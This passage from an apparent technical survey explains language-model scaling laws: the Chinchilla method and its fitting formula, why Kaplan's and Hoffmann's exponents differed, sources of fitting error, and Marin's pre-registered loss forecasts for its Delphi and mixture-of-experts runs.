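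Many teams now use a later version of the procedure, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). This DeepMind study is usually called Chinchilla, after the model it produced.

### From pilot runs to a formula

The same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Training compute is roughly 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP can train a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Before forecasting the best loss for a compute budget, a team needs to know how to divide the budget between parameters and tokens.

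Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, giving each one just enough tokens to use up the budget. As model size increased within a budget, the final loss fell and then rose, because the smallest models were too small to learn much from their data and the largest were trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget and took its lowest point as the best model size. When the nine best sizes are plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, they lie close to a straight line, and its slope shows how fast the best size grows with compute.

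To forecast the loss itself, they fitted a formula to the final losses of their pilot runs (they trained over 400 models in all):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data and training steps. The fitting software started from 4,500 combinations of values for the five constants and adjusted each combination until it could no longer bring the predicted losses closer to the measured ones. The team used a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers. With a less strict limit, the formula fitted the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

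Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed part of the data and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the formula gives the following valley for a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size (nats) | Penalty for data (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
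| 0.5 billion | 200 billion | 0.455 | 0.153 | 2.425 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.357 | 0.197 | 2.372 |
| 2.1 billion | 47 billion | 0.274 | 0.261 | 2.352 |
| 5 billion | 20 billion | 0.204 | 0.356 | 2.377 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.458 | 2.436 |

The valley is so shallow that a model less than half the best size has a loss only 0.02 nats higher. A team can therefore choose the wrong size and still get almost the best loss, but small measurement errors can move the apparent lowest point a long way.

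### From the formula to a forecast

When compute is fixed, every added parameter leaves less room for data. The best division is the one at which a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its size as it would lose from having fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In the middle row of the table, both sides equal 0.095. Solving for N and D gives

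N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). Putting these back into the formula gives the best loss for any amount of compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

The part of the loss that training can remove therefore falls as a power law in compute. With the constants above, the exponent is 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by about a third.

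Extending the curve is then a matter of arithmetic. Increasing compute a thousandfold, from 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, multiplies the removable loss by 0.29, from 0.535 to 0.156 nats, which brings the total loss to 1.97 nats. The best model for the larger budget would have 74 billion parameters and train on 1.4 trillion tokens. The extrapolation distance is 200, because that budget is 200 times the largest pilot budget of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

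The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published were fitted to nearly the same data but give a different forecast. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the two predicted losses differ by less than 0.01 nats. At 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 instead of 1.97, a difference of 3%. The recommended model size differs by a factor of 1.8, with the original constants giving 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens.

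### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated the exponents in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for parameters and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for tokens. For a hundred times more compute, Kaplan's exponents imply 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data, while equal exponents imply ten times as much of each.

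The earlier result also depended on the noise scale. Kaplan and colleagues had trained with a fixed batch size, and they used the theory of the critical batch size to estimate what each run would have needed with a better one. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and concluded that nearly all the extra data should go into larger batches, while the number of sequential steps would hardly grow (as compute to the power 0.03).

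Developers built their models accordingly. Most of the largest ones trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
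| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind would have done better to use Gopher's training compute on a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training such a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. It also correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

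This advantage may not have come entirely from the new division of compute. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so more of the test passages may have appeared in it. Its training also used a newer optimiser and stored parameters more precisely, and these changes alone improved a model of 680 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, cleaner test. For 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and the new law gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

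The usual rule of thumb became 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Small models take less compute to run, so developers often train them on far more data than the rule suggests.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate gradually over a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this reduction for runs of about 130 billion tokens, but took their losses for shorter runs from much earlier points, when the learning rate had hardly fallen. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

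Two later studies found that this explanation, though plausible, was mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one feature at a time. They used two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. The table shows the exponent for the best number of parameters after each change.

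| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.497 | 0.518 |

(The imitation starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's own figure was 0.88 before the correction for batch size.)

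When Kaplan and colleagues counted compute, they left out the language model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This understated the compute of the largest models by roughly 10% and that of the smallest by roughly 90%. They also raised the learning rate from near zero over the first 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, and some of the small models should have finished training before this warm-up ended. Their batch of half a million tokens was also too large for small models, because it left them only a few hundred training steps.

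All these choices hurt small models most. The small models seemed to need more data than they really did, so the need for data appeared to grow slowly as models got larger. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the batch size and learning rate lowered the loss considerably at small scales but only slightly at large ones. An error that shrinks as models grow tilts the fitted line, so the forecast gets worse the further the line is extended.

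*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains most of the difference between the two results without training any large models. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding parameters out of their parameter counts. These parameters form a table that gives the model a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula without the embedding parameters and used it to simulate models in Kaplan's range of sizes. A power law fitted to the simulated runs had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the Chinchilla formula implies about 0.5.

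They then trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters as a check. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule changed the exponent much less, from 0.46 to 0.58.

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their count of model size because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single, cleaner trend. Pearce and Song showed that, with this count, the relation between compute and the best model size is not a true power law, though it looks like one over a limited range. The cleaner trend in the pilot runs was therefore not evidence that the same power law would hold for larger runs.

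The two explanations overlap but don't fully agree on how much each cause matters. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to parameter counting at small scale. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, parameter counting was the largest cause but accounted for less than half of the change.

### Where Kaplan's laws contradicted each other

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their fitted laws contradict each other at large enough amounts of compute. One law gives the loss for a given amount of compute, and this loss falls as compute to the power −0.050. The other gives the lowest loss that a given amount of data allows. Under their recommended division of compute, data grows so slowly that this lowest loss falls only as compute to the power −0.03. With enough compute, the loss forecast by the first law is therefore lower than the second law allows.

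They calculated that the two curves would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), for a model with about a trillion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. The figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The obvious interpretation, they wrote, was that the laws would break down at or before that point. They also conjectured, more boldly, that language models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

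The cautious interpretation was right. Gopher and Chinchilla each used about two thirds of that compute, and at that scale Kaplan's recommended division of compute between model size and data was already clearly wasteful. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 67 billion parameters, less than a tenth of what Kaplan's law implies. When data grows as fast as the model, it does not run short as Kaplan's curves suggested. The Chinchilla formula also cannot produce this contradiction, because it combines size and data in one equation.

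There is no sign that models stopped improving at the crossing point. Meta trained Llama 3 405B with 44 times the compute at that point, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the irreducible loss, 1.69 nats, does not confirm Kaplan's 1.7, because the two studies divided text into tokens differently and the numbers are not comparable.

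### Tuning the small runs

The dispute over exponents arose partly because small models were badly tuned. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of hyperparameters per model size to get an accurate law, but found that other choices mattered less. They counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable law. Choosing the hyperparameters separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on their test model of 268 million parameters. Reducing the learning rate over each run cut that error by 98%, but a rough law was visible even without this step.

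These results seem to conflict with those of two other teams because Lourie and colleagues predicted the loss, while the other teams predicted the best model size. Pearce and Song found that the way parameters are counted was crucial, and Porian and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference. A better schedule can lower the loss at every model size without much changing which size is best, and this is roughly what Porian and colleagues observed. Counting parameters differently can change the best size while the formula still fits the losses well.

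Small models are harder to tune because more of their hyperparameters matter at once. Lourie and colleagues estimated an "effective number" of hyperparameters, γ, from random searches. In their theory, the gap between the best loss found in M random trials and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Halving the gap takes four times as many trials if γ is 4, but only about 40% more if γ is 1, as it was for their larger models.

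Trials with small models take little compute. If training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows with the square of that number. At that rate, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

The team must still choose hyperparameters for the large model without a long search. It can design the network so that the best settings stay the same at every size, or it can forecast the best settings from small runs. Porian and colleagues searched over batch sizes and learning rates for models of 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the best values, and used these to set up models of up to 901 million parameters. The search took about as much compute as the runs for the scaling law. At small batch sizes, they found clear trends only after they also adjusted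 a setting that controls how long past gradients influence the optimiser. Lourie and colleagues think that several methods of carrying settings over from small models to large ones work reasonably well because large models perform well across a range of settings. They also tried to model how the effects of hyperparameters change with size, but had no consistent success.

Tuning does not remove the uncertainty about the irreducible loss, E. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the pilot runs but diverged for larger runs, because the estimates of E varied widely. For large enough runs, the other two terms shrink towards zero, so the forecast is little more than the estimate of E.

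Runs with identical settings still differ somewhat, because each starts from random parameters and sees its data in a random order. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected results from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. The best average error they could typically achieve was 4%, and repeated runs of one model can differ by up to 3.5%. Large pilot models were generally more informative than small ones, but several small models were sometimes better than one large one because their random differences averaged out. Including losses from partway through each run also helped if they discarded roughly the first tenth of the run. Marin predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model with an error of 0.2%, which shows that a team can do much better with a single carefully controlled recipe.

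### Errors from the fitting method

A forecast can be wrong even when the measurements are perfect. Czech and colleagues examined the parabola method, which Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and other companies have used to find the best model size from the lowest point of each valley-shaped loss curve.

Unless α and β are equal, one side of the valley is steeper than the other, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. Czech and colleagues tested this on noise-free artificial data from a Chinchilla-type formula, using models between one sixteenth and 16 times the best size. The parabolas gave token counts that were about 5% too low at every budget. Because the error was a constant factor, the line through the minima had exactly the right slope but the wrong height. When one exponent was three times the other, the token counts were 23% too low. Using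 a narrower range of sizes nearly removes the bias, but in real data it also makes the valley harder to distinguish from noise.

Real experiments have other problems too. For example, most of the tested models may be too large or too small, so the lowest point of the loss curve lies near the edge of the tested range. Czech and colleagues read the pilot results for Llama 3 off Meta's published chart and fitted them in two ways. The parabola method gave an optimal number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula did. At the scale of Llama 3 405B, using that number would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). When they removed the curves that were off-centre or nearly flat, the two methods agreed.

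They recommend fitting the whole formula and suggest an easier way to do it. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so the software can calculate the best values of those three directly. It then searches over only α and β instead of all five parameters, and can check a fine grid of values to avoid getting stuck at a poor fit.

The formula may itself be too simple. It assumes that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau and colleagues found that this is not so in either of their two collections of runs, where increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. The standard formula was accurate in the middle of their grid and wrong at the corners, where small models had a great deal of data or large models had very little. Their revised version adds one constant, k:

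L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other value, the effects of model size and data depend on each other, as in Kaplan's original equation. At the compute of today's largest runs, the two versions give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of about 100. Videau and colleagues report that their version fits the measured trend more closely, but no one has measured the best ratio at that scale.

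No single procedure is best in every case. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared ways of choosing pilot runs and ways of extrapolating from them, using losses generated by a statistical model of about 2,000 real training runs. The target run always had 20 times the compute of the largest pilot run. For language models, the Chinchilla formula was more accurate than a simple power law when the pilot runs covered a regular grid, but less accurate when a search algorithm chose them. For models that match images with captions, the Chinchilla method failed to predict the best size because compute in those models does not follow the 6ND rule.

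Readers often cannot check which of these problems affects a published law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. They also judged laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues found accurate laws using models well below that size, but only after far more tuning than most teams do, and their successful test reached only about eight times the size of the largest pilot model.

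### Predicting a level and predicting a winner

Researchers often care less about a large model's exact loss than about which of two methods will produce the better model. This can be easier to predict, because an error that raises both forecasts by the same amount does not affect the comparison. But the two methods' loss curves can cross, so the method that does better in small runs may not do better in large ones.

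Lourie and colleagues tried such a comparison on where to place a language model's normalisation layers, a question that had taken the field years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network within a stable range. The original transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, has them after each block of computation ("post-norm"), while most current models have them before it ("pre-norm"). The team fitted a scaling law for each placement to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and tested it at 134 million.

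Pre-norm did better at every size tested. The forecast for larger models depends on the irreducible loss, E. If each design has its own E, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually does better, but if they share one value, pre-norm stays ahead. Both versions of the fit predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the data don't show which is right. E could be the same for both designs because it describes the text rather than the network, but an architecture might also have limits that scale can't remove.

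Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly because post-norm was much harder to tune. Even at 134 million parameters, many post-norm runs clustered around a poor result. They argue that a design with a better theoretical limit is worse in practice if engineers cannot find good settings for it. They also limit their method to comparing models trained on the same data, because changing the data changes what a given loss implies about a model's abilities.

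*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small models could identify which of two training datasets would give the better benchmark score at 1 billion parameters. The team trained models on 25 datasets, at sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three random starts. Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight scaling-law methods the team tried made better decisions for the same compute than ranking at a single size.

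Fitting a curve requires runs at several sizes, and noise in each run affects the extrapolation. Ranking small models directly avoids this but assumes that the order will be the same for larger models. That assumption failed for about one pair in five, even though the larger models had less than seven times as many parameters as the small ones.

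## Loss forecasts checked against larger runs

A predicted loss is a more exact claim than a ranking, and researchers can test it only against a larger training run. They do this in two ways. In a *retrospective hold-out*, they complete every run first, fit a curve to all but the largest, and compare the curve's prediction with the largest run's actual loss. In a *pre-registered forecast*, they publish the prediction before the large run finishes.

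Pre-registered forecasts are stronger evidence than hold-out tests because forecasters cannot adjust them to fit the result. In a hold-out test, the team can already look up the result while it decides which formula to fit, which small runs to discard and which text to measure the loss on. These choices can bias the test even if nobody cheats. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, found that a looser limit on outliers gave poor predictions for their larger held-out runs, so they used a stricter one. This was sensible, but it meant that those runs no longer tested the method independently. Teams can also leave a failed hold-out test unpublished, but everyone can see when a public forecast fails.

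In one of the larger hold-out tests, Gadre and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text to test whether a scaling law still works for models trained on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. From experiments that took 300 times less compute, they predicted the loss of two runs. One was a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per parameter. The second prediction is more useful in practice because developers often choose similar ratios.

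OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 falls between a hold-out and a pre-registered forecast. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was close to the prediction. But it published the forecast and the outcome together after the run, and did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot verify the timing or repeat the fit.

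### Delphi

Outsiders can check much more in Marin's Delphi suite, released in May 2026, because Marin published the models, code, training data sources and fitted law. It also published its forecast for the largest run in advance.

The suite starts with a recipe that determines all the training settings from the compute budget. All the models share one design, taken from the open Qwen 3 models. The optimiser is a variant of Adam called AdamH, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value. This removes the need for weight decay, the hyperparameter engineers normally use to keep weights from growing, so there is one fewer setting to carry over from small runs to large ones.

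The recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs by multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth when a run has 250 times as many tokens. Within each run, the learning rate rises for the first 10% of the steps, stays level, and falls to zero over the last 20%. These proportions are fixed, so a short run goes through the same phases as a long one, unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

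Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, count 88 runs in the suite. Of these, 81 are pilots with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. As in the Chinchilla study, Marin trained models of several sizes at each pilot budget. Marin used the other seven runs to test the law. Three used 10²¹ FLOP and three used 10²², each with a different random start, and one used 10²³. Marin also ran a separate sweep of 3,737 small runs that varied seven optimiser settings, which is far more tuning than was done for most published scaling laws.

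The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, in about 75,000 steps with a batch size of 8.4 million tokens. Training it used 333 times as much compute as the largest pilot, and Marin's forecast of its final loss was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

### Other forecasts from the same pilots

The 0.2% figure comes from one run with one random start, so it could partly be luck. A later test by Li and Liu helps to judge this. In October 2026 they used Delphi's 81 pilots to predict the seven larger runs with several methods, and compared the results with Marin's earlier forecast. They measured loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts from many sources. The table gives the average error over the seven runs.

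| Method | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN correcting a Chinchilla formula | 0.009 |
| Marin's own forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN alone | 0.053 |
| XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla formula alone | 0.149 |
| NCPL, a language model trained to predict training results | 0.204 |

TabPFN is a neural network that fills in missing values in tables. It was trained on artificial tables and needs no further training for a new problem. Li and Liu gave it the settings of each pilot run and the Chinchilla formula's error in predicting that run's loss. TabPFN then predicted the formula's error on each larger run. Combining the two worked far better than using either alone, presumably because the formula captures the general downward trend and TabPFN corrects its errors.

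Marin's average error of 0.018 nats across seven runs is larger than its 0.2% error on the largest run. If that run's loss was between 2 and 3 nats, 0.2% of it is only 0.004 to 0.006 nats. Assuming both figures refer to the same loss, the errors on the six smaller runs must have averaged about 0.02 nats, roughly four times the error on the largest. Errors normally grow as a forecast extrapolates further, but the forecast curve may have crossed the true curve near Delphi's largest run, which would make the error there unusually small. The seven-run average is probably a fairer measure of the method, and at less than 1% it is still very good.

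As usual, the error of Li and Liu's own method grew with compute, from 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. Its average error of 0.009 nats was the lowest because six of the seven runs were fairly close to the pilots, but it was considerably less accurate than Marin's forecast for the largest run, which matters most. Tests inside the pilot range did not reveal this weakness. When Li and Liu left out one pilot budget at a time and predicted it from the rest, the average error was 0.0044 nats, about a seventh of the error at 10²³ FLOP. Their comparison is also retrospective, so its results deserve less weight than a forecast Marin committed to in advance.

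The plain Chinchilla formula's error of 0.149 nats is about 5% to 7% of a loss in that range. This is at least as large as the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute in the first section's worked example. Even with excellent pilot runs, fitting can therefore introduce an error equivalent to a tenfold difference in compute.

### Forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Marin next tried to forecast models of a different design, called *mixture-of-experts*. Many layers in these models contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. Most parameters are idle for any one token, so compute depends on the number of active parameters. The first large run trained a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. It used roughly 10²³ FLOP, about the same as Delphi's largest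 run.

In May 2026, Percy Liang, one of Marin's two founders, announced that a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run had finished below its preregistered loss forecast of 2.252 (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). David Hall, the other founder, puts the gap at less than 1% (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Hall does not state the final loss, but the two accounts together place it between about 2.23 and 2.25.

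A final loss below the forecast benefits the model's users, but it is still a forecasting error, and in one respect it is more worrying than a loss above the forecast. If models keep turning out better than predicted, abilities that depend on loss arrive earlier than predicted, and people who planned around the forecast have less time than they thought.

The run also shows how quickly a scaling law goes out of date. Hall reports that the new recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe in theory, and 3.6 times in practice on the chips Marin used. The Delphi law had been accurate for Delphi models, but extending it to the next Marin model would have given an answer that was wrong several-fold in compute. Marin got a good forecast because it fitted a new law to new pilot runs. Outsiders usually do not know that a company's recipe has changed.

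A second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it too finished within 1% of its target. Larry Dial, who led the design of these models, warns that the two runs' losses are not directly comparable because Snowball's training text contained more code. Code is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so a larger share of it lowers the loss without making the model better.

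### A forecast for a run in progress

In August 2026 Marin started training a model with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) on 18 trillion tokens. The run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 times the compute of the earlier runs. Open Athena, the non-profit organisation that employs Marin's engineers, announced a public forecast of the model's Paloma score in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), based on runs 300 times smaller. It described the forecast as a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during the run.

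That condition makes the forecast harder to score. Before training finished on 5 November, the team updated the data mix, moved to a second phase of the mix, and twice lengthened the texts that the model processes at once. If the final loss is lower than forecast, these changes may be the reason. And because the forecast allows for any amount of improvement, only a loss higher than predicted could count against it. Companies also adjust large runs midway, so this problem would arise with most forecasts of commercial models.

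Li and Liu made a competing forecast of the same run. On 25 August they froze a prediction from TabPFN, using four smaller runs from Marin's series and the first five measurements of the large run, which covered 3.84% of its training. By 24 September, 14 more measurements had appeared, the last at 14.6% of training. The frozen forecast had an average error of 0.022 nats. Marin's official law, fitted to the same four smaller runs, was off by 0.058 nats, or about 2.5%. Hall had written on 3 September that the run was "lining up with our predictions". That is true at the scale of a chart, but the match was less precise than in the Delphi result.

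The comparison is a little unfair to Marin, because its law did not use the run's early measurements. Without them, TabPFN's average error was 0.079 nats, worse than Marin's, so most of TabPFN's advantage came from those measurements. Li and Liu also admit that they settled the scoring rules only after the first two new measurements arrived, and that their proof of timing is a dated entry in a code repository, not an independent registry.

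The forecast for the end of the run was a loss of 2.031, with a 90% interval from 1.850 to 2.455. By 24 September, with more than four fifths of the training still to go, the loss had already fallen to 2.2525, so the upper part of that interval was no longer plausible. All 14 early measurements fell inside their intervals, but the intervals were wide enough to make that easy.

Measurements from early in a run do not always improve the forecast of its later loss. When Li and Liu gave TabPFN the first 20% of each of Delphi's seven larger runs, the average error on the rest of the curve fell by 56%, but the forecast improved for only four of the seven. When they gave it the first half of each run, the forecast improved for three.

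### Many curves fit the same pilots

The wide gap between Marin's forecast and the plain Chinchilla fit makes it unclear how much the pilots constrain a forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (see the first section) found that equally well-fitting curves can differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predict for a given loss. Their four series included Delphi, the Chinchilla data and the pilots for Llama 3.

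Ordinary fitting software returns the best curve it found from its starting points, but it cannot show whether a better curve exists or how many others are nearly as good. To find out, Mlodozeniec and Frei use *branch and bound*, which rules out whole regions of possible constants at a time.

They first rewrite each penalty term. For a law with a single input x, such as compute, the formula becomes

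L = E + C·r^s, where s = log(x/x_min) and r = e^(−α)

Here x_min is the smallest pilot, C is the removable loss at that pilot, and r lies between 0 and 1. Raising E, C or r never lowers the predicted loss at any pilot, so a whole box of possible constants can be checked without testing each curve. For example, a box might have E between 1.7 and 1.8, C between 1.2 and 1.3, and some range for r. At the smallest pilot s is zero, so every curve in the box predicts a loss between 2.9 and 3.1. If the measured loss was 3.2, every curve misses it by at least 0.1.

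The sum of these unavoidable errors over all the pilots is a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box. If that bound is higher than the error of a curve the search has already found, the software discards the box, because it cannot contain the best curve. Otherwise the software cuts the box in half and checks each half. The search ends when no remaining box could contain a curve that improves on the current best by more than a chosen tolerance.

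To bound a forecast, the software runs a similar search but starts with the box that allows the highest loss for the target run. It discards boxes that cannot fit the pilots within the tolerance and splits those still in doubt. When every curve in the box at the top of the list fits within the tolerance, that box's highest prediction is the upper bound. A similar search that starts with the lowest loss gives the lower bound. Every curve that fits within the tolerance predicts a loss within these bounds.

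The factor of 75 mentioned in the first section came from artificial data with a three-constant law, for which finding each bound took less than a minute. The Chinchilla formula has five constants, and finding bounds tight enough for the real data would have taken more computation than the researchers had available. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from an ordinary search for extreme curves, which can miss the most extreme ones, so the true ranges are at least that wide.

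The method could still measure how good the usual fits were. With 3,125 starting points, roughly the density Hoffmann and colleagues used, the fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, depending on the series. On the Llama 3 pilots, a search from only 32 starting points found a better curve than the search from 3,125.

These ranges leave out random variation between runs, because each pilot in the four series is a single run. They also assume that the formula is right. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used a simulation to test the confidence intervals that standard regression gives such forecasts. The intervals were too narrow beyond the compute range of the fitted runs, because the usual assumptions about errors and the shape of the curve no longer held.

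Marin could forecast a run well from pilots that permit very different curves because it used extra assumptions to help choose one curve, as forecasters usually do. Mlodozeniec and Frei were instead looking for the most extreme curves. For the 535-billion-parameter run, for instance, Marin set the irreducible loss at 1.5 nats instead of estimating it. Fixing this constant greatly narrows the range of possible curves, though the pilots can hardly confirm the choice. A good forecast is therefore evidence for the team's judgement as well as its data, and another team with the same pilots might not do as well.

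### From an error in loss to an error in compute

An invented example shows why errors that look tiny in loss become so large in compute. Let c be compute in units of the smallest pilot, and suppose that a team has pilots from c = 1 to c = 100. Two curves fit them:

Low floor: L = 1.7 + 1.3c^(−0.10)

High floor: L = 1.9 + 1.1c^(−0.1244)

| Compute (c) | Loss, low floor | Loss, high floor | Difference |
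|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.733 | 2.726 | 0.24% |
| 100 | 2.520 | 2.520 | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.218 | 2.250 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.027 | 2.097 | 3.5% |

Within the pilot range, the curves differ by at most about 0.25%. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by more than that, so the team has no way to choose between the curves. Even at 10,000 times the compute of the largest pilot (the bottom row of the table), the predicted losses are only 3.5% apart, so either curve would look like a decent forecast if judged by loss.

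The two curves give different dates for a model reaching a loss of 2.0. On the low-floor curve, the removable part has to shrink from 1.3 to 0.3, which takes (1.3/0.3)^10, or 2.3 million units of compute. On the high-floor curve, it has to shrink from 1.1 to 0.1, which takes 235 million units, about 100 times as much compute. If the compute of the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the forecasts differ by 2.9 years. At 2.5-fold growth, they differ by five years. The low-floor curve reaches a loss of 1.85 at about 2.4 billion units, but the high-floor curve never does.

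This happens because both curves are nearly flat by then. On a power law with exponent b, reducing the removable loss by a small percentage takes about 1/b times that percentage in extra compute, so with b = 0.10 a 1% reduction takes about 10% more compute. As the loss approaches its floor, a fixed error in nats also becomes a larger fraction of the removable loss. Around a loss of 2.0, a 1% error in the loss corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute on the low-floor curve and a factor of 6 on the high-floor curve.

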